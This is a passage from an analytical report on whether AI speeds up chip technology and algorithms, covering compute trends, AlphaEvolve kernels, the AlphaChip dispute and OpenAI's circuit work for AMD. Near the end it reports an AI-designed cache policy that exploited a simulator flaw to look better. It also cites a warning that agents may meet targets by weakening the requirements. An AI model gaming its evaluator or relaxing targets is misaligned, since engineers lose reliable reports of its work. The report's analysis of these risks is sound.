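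The last step, from 6 to 4, allows for physical limits. Forethought expects six orders of magnitude of improvement from chip technology, but only about two are available within the current paradigm. The rest would bring chips close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The *Takeoff speeds report* does not investigate these limits in detail. It assumes that r falls towards zero as chips approach them, but notes that progress could be faster in a new paradigm.

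An average r of 4 does not show when acceleration would stop, which happens when r falls to 1. Suppose r falls linearly from 6 to 0 over six orders of magnitude of improvement. It stays above 1 for the first five, so the limits hardly matter over most of that range. If only the two orders of magnitude in the current paradigm are available, the same decline brings r to 1 after a roughly 46-fold improvement. A strong feedback loop could produce that improvement quickly. If all research inputs rose tenfold and the old return of 5.2 held, price-performance would improve about 37-fold in less than two years. Further acceleration would then depend on a different kind of computer, for which there is no record of research returns.

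Only the 5 in Forethought's chain comes from historical measurements. A more cautious calculation could start with the 4.3 from 2008–2018, give thought a 40% share, and leave out the gain in capability. That gives an r of 1.7, which would fall below 1 if approaching the limits halved it. The historical data make a self-accelerating chip technology loop plausible, but much of the margin above 1 in Forethought's estimate comes from the 60% share and the doubling for capability.

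### Better chips or more chips?

Epoch AI has more recent figures, though many combine better chips with greater spending. In a 2025 newsletter, it reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. Performance therefore grows about 2.5 times a year and cost about 1.9 times, so performance per dollar grows about 1.3 times. Greater spending accounts for almost 70% of the doublings in performance.

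The number of chips in these supercomputers grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of Epoch AI's study. This leaves a factor of about 1.6 for performance per chip. But system cost per chip also rises by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Performance per chip therefore overstates technical progress, since part of the improvement comes from buyers spending more on each chip.

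Record data centres give a rough idea of how fast energy efficiency is improving. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together these trends imply that compute per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. But the two records may belong to different sites, and they cover only about two years. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power grew around fourfold, which implies that compute per watt grew by a factor of about 1.3. This is weaker evidence, because the estimate of computing power already assumes a certain improvement in efficiency.

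By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia processor used as a common unit. These AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025.

The stock keeps growing even if chip sales stay the same, so new sales are a better guide to whether growth is speeding up. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly six in 2023, when Epoch AI observed a surge led by the H100. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, most of the 2.5-fold growth must come from higher spending.

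The same distinction appears in sales of TPUs, the AI processors that Broadcom supplies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, and greater volume accounted for almost three quarters of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that installed compute can grow quickly with only modest improvements in the chips.

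### Has AI already sped up hardware progress?

The available figures show no clear acceleration in price-performance. It grew by a factor of about 1.32 a year for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, and by about 1.33 a year for the supercomputers in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated 1.35 in 2025. These estimates cover different equipment, and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. None extends into 2026, when OpenAI reported using its models to improve its own chip and AMD's.

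A newer measure from Epoch AI shows faster growth. Capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The same nominal computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work. Price-performance based on arithmetic alone misses such gains, which may come from improvements such as faster memory. However, one year of growth cannot show an acceleration, and the comparison does not show whether AI contributed to the gains.

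Even a substantial contribution from AI would be hard to see so early. Suppose AI raised the growth of price-performance from 1.35 to 1.45 times a year. After two years, price-performance would be only about 15% higher than without AI, and uneven progress between chip generations could easily hide that difference. If a whole processor improved by the 14% that OpenAI reported for its best AMD circuits, the gain would equal about five months of ordinary progress. Prices can also hide an improvement, because a manufacturer whose chips are scarce can charge more for a better design and keep the gain as profit.

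New designs also take time to appear in sales figures. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin generation by the time of Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, but its latest results, for the quarter ending in July, included no Rubin sales. Chips that engineers were designing with AI tools in 2026 will mostly appear even later.

An acceleration would also be hard to attribute to AI, because more human research could produce the same result. Nvidia's research spending, for example, grew by about 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. But AI could be contributing even if growth stayed steady. The report expected price-performance to grow more slowly during the 2020s because cumulative research was growing more slowly, and AI might be offsetting that expected slowdown in price-performance.

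## Can new mathematics get more out of existing chips?

Better algorithms are the shortest route from a discovery to more capable AI, because they run on the machines that data centres already have. They are part of Forethought's software loop.

Most of the potential lies in matrix multiplication, which dominates the running time of language models, according to *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, turns one list of numbers into another by computing weighted sums. Doing this for many lists at once means multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others, contains two more matrix products (*AVO*, 2026).

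The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions, because each of the n² entries in the product is a sum of n products. For n = 4,096, that comes to about 137 billion operations.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

For two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, the ordinary method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his products as follows:

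p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the result:

c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆

c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂

c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆

c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

The second entry is the easiest to check. In p₁ + p₂ the two terms with a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as it should.

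This doesn't help with single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the entries can also be large blocks of a bigger matrix. Multiplying two blocks with 1,000 rows and columns takes about two billion operations, while adding them takes only a million, so avoiding one block multiplication in eight saves far more work than the extra additions create. The trick can also be repeated inside each block. Using it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

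Fewer operations still need not mean a faster program, because the chip has to write the intermediate sums to memory and read them back. Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for when the exchange pays off. For two n × n matrices and one round of Strassen's method, it simplifies to

n / 26 > F / B

where F is the number of operations the chip performs per second and B is how many numbers it can move to or from memory per second. The method saves n³/4 operations but spends time moving about 6.5n² numbers to prepare and combine the blocks. If a chip can do 100 operations in the time it takes to move one number, the matrices need more than 2,600 rows before there is any gain. At 4,096 rows the method would save about 5% of the time, although it saves 12.5% of the multiplications. If the ratio is 400, the threshold rises to 10,400 rows. Chips whose arithmetic improves faster than their memory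 therefore make this kind of mathematics less useful.

The method gives no gain when memory limits the speed, as it does when a language model generates its answer piece by piece. It helps more in training and in processing a long prompt, where the matrices are large. FalconGEMM, a program that picks the fastest method for each matrix size, outperformed the best standard software by an average of 7.5% to 12% on two Nvidia processors, across 960 matrix sizes from three AI models. Zhu and colleagues also report average gains of 11% to 18% when complete models processed their input, which suggests that those runs used favourable sizes. They did not test Nvidia's fastest processors, and they planned to release the code only on publication.

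### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

FalconGEMM takes its matrix multiplication methods from AlphaTensor, which DeepMind released in 2022. AlphaTensor treated the search for such methods as a single-player game and learned to play it. For 4 × 4 matrices, it beat Strassen's 49 multiplications only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, so that improvement is of no use for ordinary neural networks.

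Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can search for any program whose quality a computer can score. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model then modifies some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, the system adds them to its collection, and the cycle repeats. The evaluator discards bad ideas, so people don't have to read them.

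AlphaEvolve approached matrix multiplication by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods. After 15 rounds of changes, the program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting, but Dumas and colleagues point out that the mathematician Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result in November 2024.

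The original version was also impractical for AI because neural networks use real numbers, and one complex multiplication requires at least three real ones. Within about a month, Dumas and colleagues found an equivalent method that needs only ordinary fractions. They changed coordinates in ways that cancel out in the final product, so the number of multiplications stays at 48.

Rounding errors were another weakness, because fast methods tend to magnify them and AI chips often work with only 8 or 16 bits per number. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) present a version whose errors grow more slowly with matrix size than those of their first one. It needs 284 operations besides the 48 multiplications. A different version, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026),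 needs 204.

Two rounds of Strassen's original method need 49 multiplications and 198 other operations. The 48-multiplication method therefore saves one multiplication but adds six additions or similar steps. On large blocks, this cuts the arithmetic by about 2%, before counting any extra memory traffic. Google DeepMind does not list the method among the results it has put to use.

### What a faster kernel is worth

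The practical gains came from more routine improvements. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Because the chip's fast memory cannot hold whole matrices, the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the choice of tiles determines how often it must refetch the same numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to tile one matrix multiplication used in Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind, this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

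The difference between 23% and 1% follows from the kernel's share of the work. If a kernel takes the share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the new running time, as a fraction of the old one, is

T = 1 − f + f/s

With s = 1.23, the time saved is about 0.19f, so a saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up only about 5.3% of training time. The table shows the saving from the same speedup if the kernel had a larger share.

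| Kernel's share of running time | Total time saved if the kernel is 1.23 times as fast | If it is twice as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 5.6% | 15% | 30% |
| 70% | 13% | 35% | 70% |

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention in tiles, by up to 32.5%. How much this speeds up the whole model depends on the share of running time spent on attention, which varies with the model and the length of the text.

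In another result, AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg, the software that distributes jobs among Google's machines. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be the capacity of 7,000 machines.

These gains are small compared with the usual pace of progress. If the 1% and the 0.7% both applied to the same training run, they would equal about three weeks of ordinary improvement in the price-performance of chips, or less than a week of ordinary progress in software. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose improvements, so the 1% saving in training Gemini is literally a feedback loop. But making a Gemini model 1% cheaper to train hardly makes it better at finding the next improvement.

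Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports some much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and the software company Schrödinger made its simulations of molecular forces about four times as fast. Google reduced unnecessary writing to storage in its Spanner database by 20%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Engineers had probably worked far more on Google's most important kernels than on Klarna's model, so the kernels had less room for improvement.

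*Xe-Forge* (2026), which describes AI-written kernels for Intel graphics processors, shows a similar pattern. Nine kernels ran more than five times as fast as the best existing version, and one became 23 times as fast by combining several passes into one. But most of the matrix multiplication kernels were already close to the hardware's limit of 160 trillion operations per second. A kernel running at 80% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 25% faster unless someone finds a method that needs fewer operations.

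This ceiling makes kernel optimisation unlikely to sustain acceleration, but the work has to be redone for each new chip. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cuts this work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. New chips could then reach their full speed sooner, which would also slightly shorten the hardware loop. AlphaEvolve has also contributed to chip design by changing the circuits of Google's own AI chips.

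Nobody outside Google can check the figures for Gemini or Borg, but other groups have reproduced the method. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. Companies can obtain similar improvements without Google's system, so these are likely to spread quickly, and no large AI developer can expect to keep the advantage for long.

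### Does AI-written mathematics help computing?

AI produced far more mathematics in 2026 than in earlier years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports full or partial solutions to ten long-standing problems. Anthropic and Google also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Scientific American reported that experts complained that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

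On 6 October OpenAI followed with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

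OpenAI has translated about 42% of the main results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, and that it also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

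Checking may take a long time because some of the papers are hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Unclear papers also make it harder for engineers to find any usable method in the collection. AlphaEvolve's kernels are easier to check because anyone with the right chip can time them.

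Some of the subjects concern computing. The ten results that OpenAI announced before the 722 manuscripts include work on arithmetic circuit complexity, according to the list reprinted by Human Progress. This field studies how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs, the question Strassen answered for small matrices. But many of its theorems prove that a calculation needs at least a certain number of steps, so progress in the field may not produce faster programs.

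The most prominent claim about computing among the 722 manuscripts is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems too hard to solve exactly. One example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links. If the conjecture is true and the hardest problems of this kind have no fast exact solution, no fast method can guarantee more. A correct proof would be a major achievement, but engineers would learn from it where to stop looking for better methods. AlphaEvolve has contributed similar results about the limits of approximation, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

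The model's claimed solution of a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, also does not reduce the computation needed to simulate fluids. It concerns whether solutions to the equations stay well behaved, not how to compute them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the claimed solution took 88 hours to find and 17 more to formalise and verify.

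None of the main results reported so far offers a faster way to train or run AI. One of the hundreds of less prominent papers could contain one, but even a correct and more efficient algorithm may be useless in practice. Mathematicians have known for decades how to multiply matrices in roughly n^2.4 steps, far fewer than Strassen's n^2.81 for large n. Nobody uses these methods, because they only become faster for matrices much too large for any real computer.

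## How much does AI improve chip design?

Chip designers can change the hardware that limits even a better algorithm, for example by shrinking a chip's arithmetic circuits or moving memory closer to them. Most of their work is writing code and testing it with other programs. AI can help with this without a laboratory, so design is the part of the chip technology loop where AI can take part most easily.

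### From specification to tape-out

Chip design starts with a specification, such as a required speed and a power limit. Architects then choose the chip's main blocks, the memory each block gets and the connections between them. People still make the fundamental decisions at this stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. AI mostly helps with smaller jobs, such as turning loosely worded instructions into a form that design software can process. For example, the chip design researcher Igor Markov says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that formalising the layout of the metal network that carries power across a chip used to take a couple of days. It now takes a couple of hours, although someone still has to check the result.

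Engineers next describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies which values the chip stores at each clock tick and how it computes the next ones. A synthesis program then translates the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made logic circuits. Language models can write and rewrite RTL much as they do other code.

During verification, engineers simulate the design on test inputs. They also check some properties with formal tools, which can prove that a property holds for every possible input. AI can write tests, analyse failures and suggest repairs.

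Finally, software places the cells and larger blocks on the chip and routes the wires between them. If every signal arrives in time and the layout obeys the factory's rules, the design is ready for tape-out. The main suppliers of design software added machine learning to their tools in the early 2020s, at first mostly for this stage. According to Synopsys, one of these suppliers, customers have completed more than 100 production tape-outs with its DSO.ai tool, with productivity gains of over three times and, at best, power savings of 25%.

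The stages overlap, because a wire that turns out too long may force a change in the RTL. Newer systems are designed to automate these repeated revisions. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys announced a model called GPT-Synopsys (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI, Synopsys team up to build GPT model for AI-powered chip design*). An engineer gives it a goal, such as lower power, and it runs the Synopsys tools, interprets their output, changes the design and repeats the process. The engineer then reviews the result. Markov is most optimistic about this kind of high-level control, which includes recognising early that a run will fail.

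Synopsys has also reported a speedup of up to 50 times in producing validated RTL. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against reading such figures as reductions in the time to deliver a chip. Suppliers choose different tasks and baselines, so their speedups cannot be compared or multiplied together.

### AlphaChip and the placement dispute

The best-documented dispute about AI in chip design concerns AlphaChip, Google's system for placing macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. The positions of macros largely determine how long a chip's wires must be. AlphaChip places macros one at a time, then receives a score based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. Over many attempts, it learns which positions score well.

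In June 2021 its developers reported in *Nature* that it took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than two conventional methods, the academic placement program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve its score. Early in the search it also accepts some that worsen the score, to avoid getting stuck.

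A 2022 study by another group at Google claimed that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. An internal committee declined to publish it, saying the experiments did not support its conclusions. In February 2023 a team led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng published an attempted replication that also cast doubt on the *Nature* results. *Nature* opened an investigation that year and in September 2024 published an addendum to the original article. Two months later Markov repeated the criticisms in a review that relied on the Google study and the replication.

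AlphaChip's developers replied that month in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that the replication had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other blocks before placing a new one. They said it had also used one-twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested the method on outdated chip technologies. They added that AlphaChip had supplied 10 layouts for one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 for the next and 25 for the one after that. They also reported a blind internal comparison from 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties, but licence terms prevented Google from publishing the details.

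Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have since repeated the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised through November 2025). They started from Google's released pre-trained model, used about ten times as many data-collection processes as before, doubled the recommended training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They got better scores on Google's public test block than Google's published reference run did, which suggests that they ran the method correctly.

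The updated results still favour the older methods. Across nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven and a better score in six, although AlphaChip did better on timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip on final chip measurements in five of the six cases with large designs. On a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in the oldest of the three technologies, AlphaChip needed 64 hours on a server with eight graphics processors and several supporting machines. A commercial program from Cadence took 20 minutes on eight processor threads and produced 30% shorter wiring.

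Goldie and colleagues had objected to comparisons with commercial software, because newer versions might have borrowed from AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran a 2019-series version of the Cadence program on one design, and its results were similar to those of later versions.

Both camps have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and her co-authors built AlphaChip. They note that Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he co-wrote the Google study he reviewed. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce.

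The dispute remains open because Google has not released its production blocks and has released only part of the code and data behind the *Nature* article. Google has little reason to put inferior layouts into chips worth billions of dollars, so AlphaChip probably works well on the blocks where Google uses it. But no public test shows that it beats the best conventional software.

Even a clear improvement in layout would have a limited effect on the chip. In the BlackParrot example, the layout with 30% less wiring used only 3% less power. AlphaChip's score was also a poor guide to the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues found that, among good layouts, the score had almost no correlation with timing and only a weak one with power. An AI system can therefore keep improving such a score without improving the chip.

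### Smaller circuits in Jalapeño and AMD's chips

OpenAI's work starts earlier in the process, with the RTL. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it began using a small model, o3-mini, on its Jalapeño chip in early 2025. The models looked for equivalent circuits that needed fewer cells, for example by having several operations share the same hardware, or by dividing a calculation differently between clock cycles so that the chip stored fewer intermediate results.

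The 13% saving in cell area was in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and the 10% saving was in the matrix unit. Both figures are the team's estimates. The redesigned circuits work in the manufactured chip, but the savings are relative to a version of the units that was never manufactured, so the size of the savings depends on how good that version would have been.

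OpenAI gave somewhat different figures earlier, at the Hot Chips conference in August. It reported a saving of 8% for what appears to be the same vector unit and much larger gains for single circuits, including 56% for one multiplier, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The gain is smaller for a whole unit than for a single circuit because a unit also contains parts that the models improved less or not at all.

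OpenAI's model rewrote the RTL (the code describing the circuit's logic) for AMD's graphics processor and used Synopsys tools to check that each block still behaved as before. The best reported gain was 14% in PPA (power, performance and area). AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture and added others to the files for future versions. AMD also verified single-digit gains in key blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

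AMD's decision to manufacture some of these circuits is better evidence than a benchmark score, since a mistake would be expensive. But the 14% is OpenAI's figure, and OpenAI does not explain how it combines power, performance and area into one percentage. OpenAI also benefits from good news about AMD's chips. OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to deploy six gigawatts of AMD processors, under which it can receive up to 160 million AMD shares, partly depending on AMD's share price.

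Suppose that the improved blocks use half of the chip's energy and now do 14% more work per joule. The formula for a faster kernel also applies here, with energy in place of time. The chip needs

0.5 + 0.5/1.14 ≈ 0.939

times as much energy for the same work, so it does about 6.5% more work per joule. At the usual pace of about 1.35 times a year, that is two and a half months of ordinary progress. If the 14% is instead a saving in area, half the chip shrinks by 14% and the whole chip by 7%. A factory could then fit about 7.5% more chips on a wafer, worth almost three months.

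| Gain in the improved blocks | Their share of the chip's energy use | Gain for the whole chip | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | All | 14% | 5.2 months |
| 14% | Half | 6.5% | 2.5 months |
| 14% | A quarter | 3.2% | 1.2 months |
| 7% | Half | 3.4% | 1.3 months |

The last row may be closest to the truth, because the 14% is a best case.

### A test on two small processors

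OpenAI also tested whether newer models are better at chip design, using two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model received the existing RTL and had to make the processor execute more instructions per second. In the other, it received only written requirements and the connections to the rest of the system, and had to design the processor.

A design scored zero if it failed a simulation check or took up more than 16 times the original area. For the others, OpenAI measured the instructions completed per clock cycle on programs the models had not seen, and multiplied this by an estimated clock speed to get throughput. The best throughput observed for each processor counted as 1.0.

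The evaluation included 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models scored higher when they started from written requirements than when they improved the existing code.

OpenAI's explanation is that a model that starts from scratch can leave out features of the original processor, such as performance counters and some instructions, that do little for speed on the test programs. This makes the result weaker evidence of a talent for original design than it first appears. OpenAI says a more realistic test would require those features, limit area more tightly and check timing after physical synthesis, when the positions of the cells are known.

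The area limit matters most for AI chips, which get their speed from many copies of the same circuit. A processor that is twice as fast but 16 times as large does only an eighth as much work per unit of area, yet it would still score higher in this test. The results suggest that general progress in language models carries over to chip design, but they are a poor guide to how much better a commercial chip would become.

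### New mechanisms and whole processors

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new mechanisms, whereas rewriting a circuit leaves its function unchanged. The system used Google's AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor. When it is full, the policy determines which data to discard, and a bad choice means the processor must wait for slower memory.

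AlphaEvolve wrote each policy as code for a processor simulator, which measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. In two days, it produced a policy that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on programs from Google's data centres. On a standard set of programs that researchers had studied for years, it took 18 days to achieve a 0.9% gain. Based on estimates from the inventors of earlier policies, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the system worked three to five times as fast as people.

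One of the new mechanisms uses a two-bit counter to record how often the processor has used each piece of data, and tends to keep the data used most often. The policy that won on Google's programs learns from every access instead of waiting until the cache discards something. These are small but real inventions. The larger gain is partly due to weak competing policies. The policy that had been best on the standard programs performed worse on Google's than a simple rule that discards whatever the processor has gone longest without using. ArchAgent also developed and tested its winning policy on the same 11 programs, although the final test used longer runs.

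The system also produced an early policy that exploited a flaw in the simulator. The policy seemed 3% to 4% better, but only because the simulator lost some of the data that the processor was supposed to write to memory. The simulator had a check against this, but the researchers had left it out when compiling to save time. They also had to confirm by hand that the policies were practical to build, because the simulator does not calculate area or clock speed.

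A full simulation of one processor core can take more than 12 hours, and simulations of several cores often take two to four days. Each simulation uses only one processor thread, so faster chips would shorten it but more chips would not. The follow-up project, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), applies the approach to prefetching, in which a processor fetches data before a program requests it.

Some improvements do not require a new chip. Gupta and colleagues gave one policy 13 adjustable settings and let the system tune them for each program, which raised the advantage over the earlier record to more than 2%. If a manufacturer built such settings into a chip, AI could keep improving it after delivery.

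The startup Architect Labs claims a much larger role for AI. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, a processor for AI in robots and drones. The company says its system then produced the RTL, tests and firmware in less than two weeks. So far, Redwood runs only on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other circuits at lower speed.

On the FPGA, Redwood generated 12.1 tokens per second with a small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, according to the Russian trade-press report *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*. Architect Labs projects 49 tokens per second and 3.4 times Nvidia's performance per watt for a version made in an 8-nanometre process. The projected speed is about what the same design would reach with a clock four times as fast. In another experiment, a language model running on Redwood helped find faster ways to perform its own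 operations. This is a small but complete feedback loop, though the improvements were narrow and nobody has reported a second round.

The company's next project, Frostbite, is a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. AI agents also chose the architecture, though people picked the programs it should run well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core across 25 programs. On the 15 programs the agents had not used for tuning, the ratio was 3.83, and on the worst of those it was 1.15. These results come from a simulated 7-nanometre design. Architect Labs says it cannot name the comparison core for legal reasons, and has not yet tested Frostbite against larger and faster kinds of processor.

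Frostbite's development also shows how far off early estimates can be. The company deleted the agents' first 141-page design document because many of its numbers were physically impossible. Later, the clock speed fell from 800 megahertz in early synthesis to 500 in the final layout. OpenAI's test on small processors stops before layout, so it would not have detected such a drop.

| Project | What AI did | What exists | Source of the headline figures |
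|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Placed large blocks | Production chips | Google, disputed by Cheng and colleagues |
| Jalapeño | Reduced the size of arithmetic circuits | Manufactured samples | OpenAI |
| AMD graphics processor | Rewrote RTL for some blocks | Some changes sent for manufacture | OpenAI |
| ArchAgent | Invented cache policies | Simulation only | Its developers at Google and Berkeley |
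| Redwood | Wrote RTL, tests and firmware | Reprogrammable chip | Architect Labs |
| Frostbite | Chose the architecture and wrote the RTL | Simulation only | Architect Labs |

The developers of each project measured its success themselves. Only AlphaChip has had a detailed outside test, and it did worse in that test than its developers had reported.

### Who checks the design?

Correcting an error in a chip may require a new round of manufacturing, while software can be fixed with an update. Errors are common even without AI. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of custom chip projects succeeded on the first manufacturing run, and 75% ran late. A supplier of design tools sponsored the survey and the answers are self-reported, but the results suggest that much of the delay would remain even if RTL code were written faster.

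How well engineers can check AI output depends on the task. If a model rewrites a multiplier, an equivalence checker can prove that the old and new circuits always give the same answer. OpenAI's work for AMD mostly involves rewriting existing circuits in this way, which makes its claim of correct circuits fairly credible. A new processor has no old version to compare against, so engineers must first write down everything it should do. A formal proof can then miss bugs if that description is wrong or incomplete.

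Simulation provides weaker evidence, because a design can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Drawing on experience at Meta and two universities, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Academia x Industry* that AI now often produces both a design and its tests. If it misinterprets the specification, the same mistake can appear in both, and the faulty design will pass. For this reason, it is good practice in chip design to keep designing and test writing separate.

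Wang adds that an AI agent might meet a target by weakening it, for instance by relaxing the required clock speed. He proposes that the agent should not control the requirements or decide whether to accept a change. He would also measure progress by the time until engineers accept a change, because AI can easily generate more candidate designs than they and their tools can examine. His article argues this without measurements from real projects, but ArchAgent's exploitation of its simulator is a good example of the danger.

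AI could also take over more of the checking. Architect Labs' agents write Frostbite's specification in a language that a proof checker can process, which the company says prevents many errors. People still have to decide whether the specification describes the chip they want.

### A year of progress in under five months?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the AMD work as "roughly an additional year of progress" in less than five months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly praised the results but did not mention a year of progress in her statement.

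The usual hardware trend improves price-performance by 35% a year, far more than the AMD changes can. OpenAI probably means a year of improving circuits by hand, without the gains from new manufacturing processes, better memory or a new architecture. Its account includes no calculation, and nobody can know what AMD's engineers would have achieved in the same months without the model.

If the claim is accurate in this narrower sense, circuit work went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. Suppose a normal year of circuit work improves the whole chip by 6.5%, as in the earlier example, which is about a fifth of the yearly trend in logarithmic terms. With a permanent 2.4-fold speedup, price-performance would then grow about 1.48 times a year instead of 1.35. That acceleration would be valuable, though modest compared with the growth of AI spending. Sustaining it would require the models to keep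 finding savings after they have used up the easy ones. OpenAI expects further gains but has reported only this first round.

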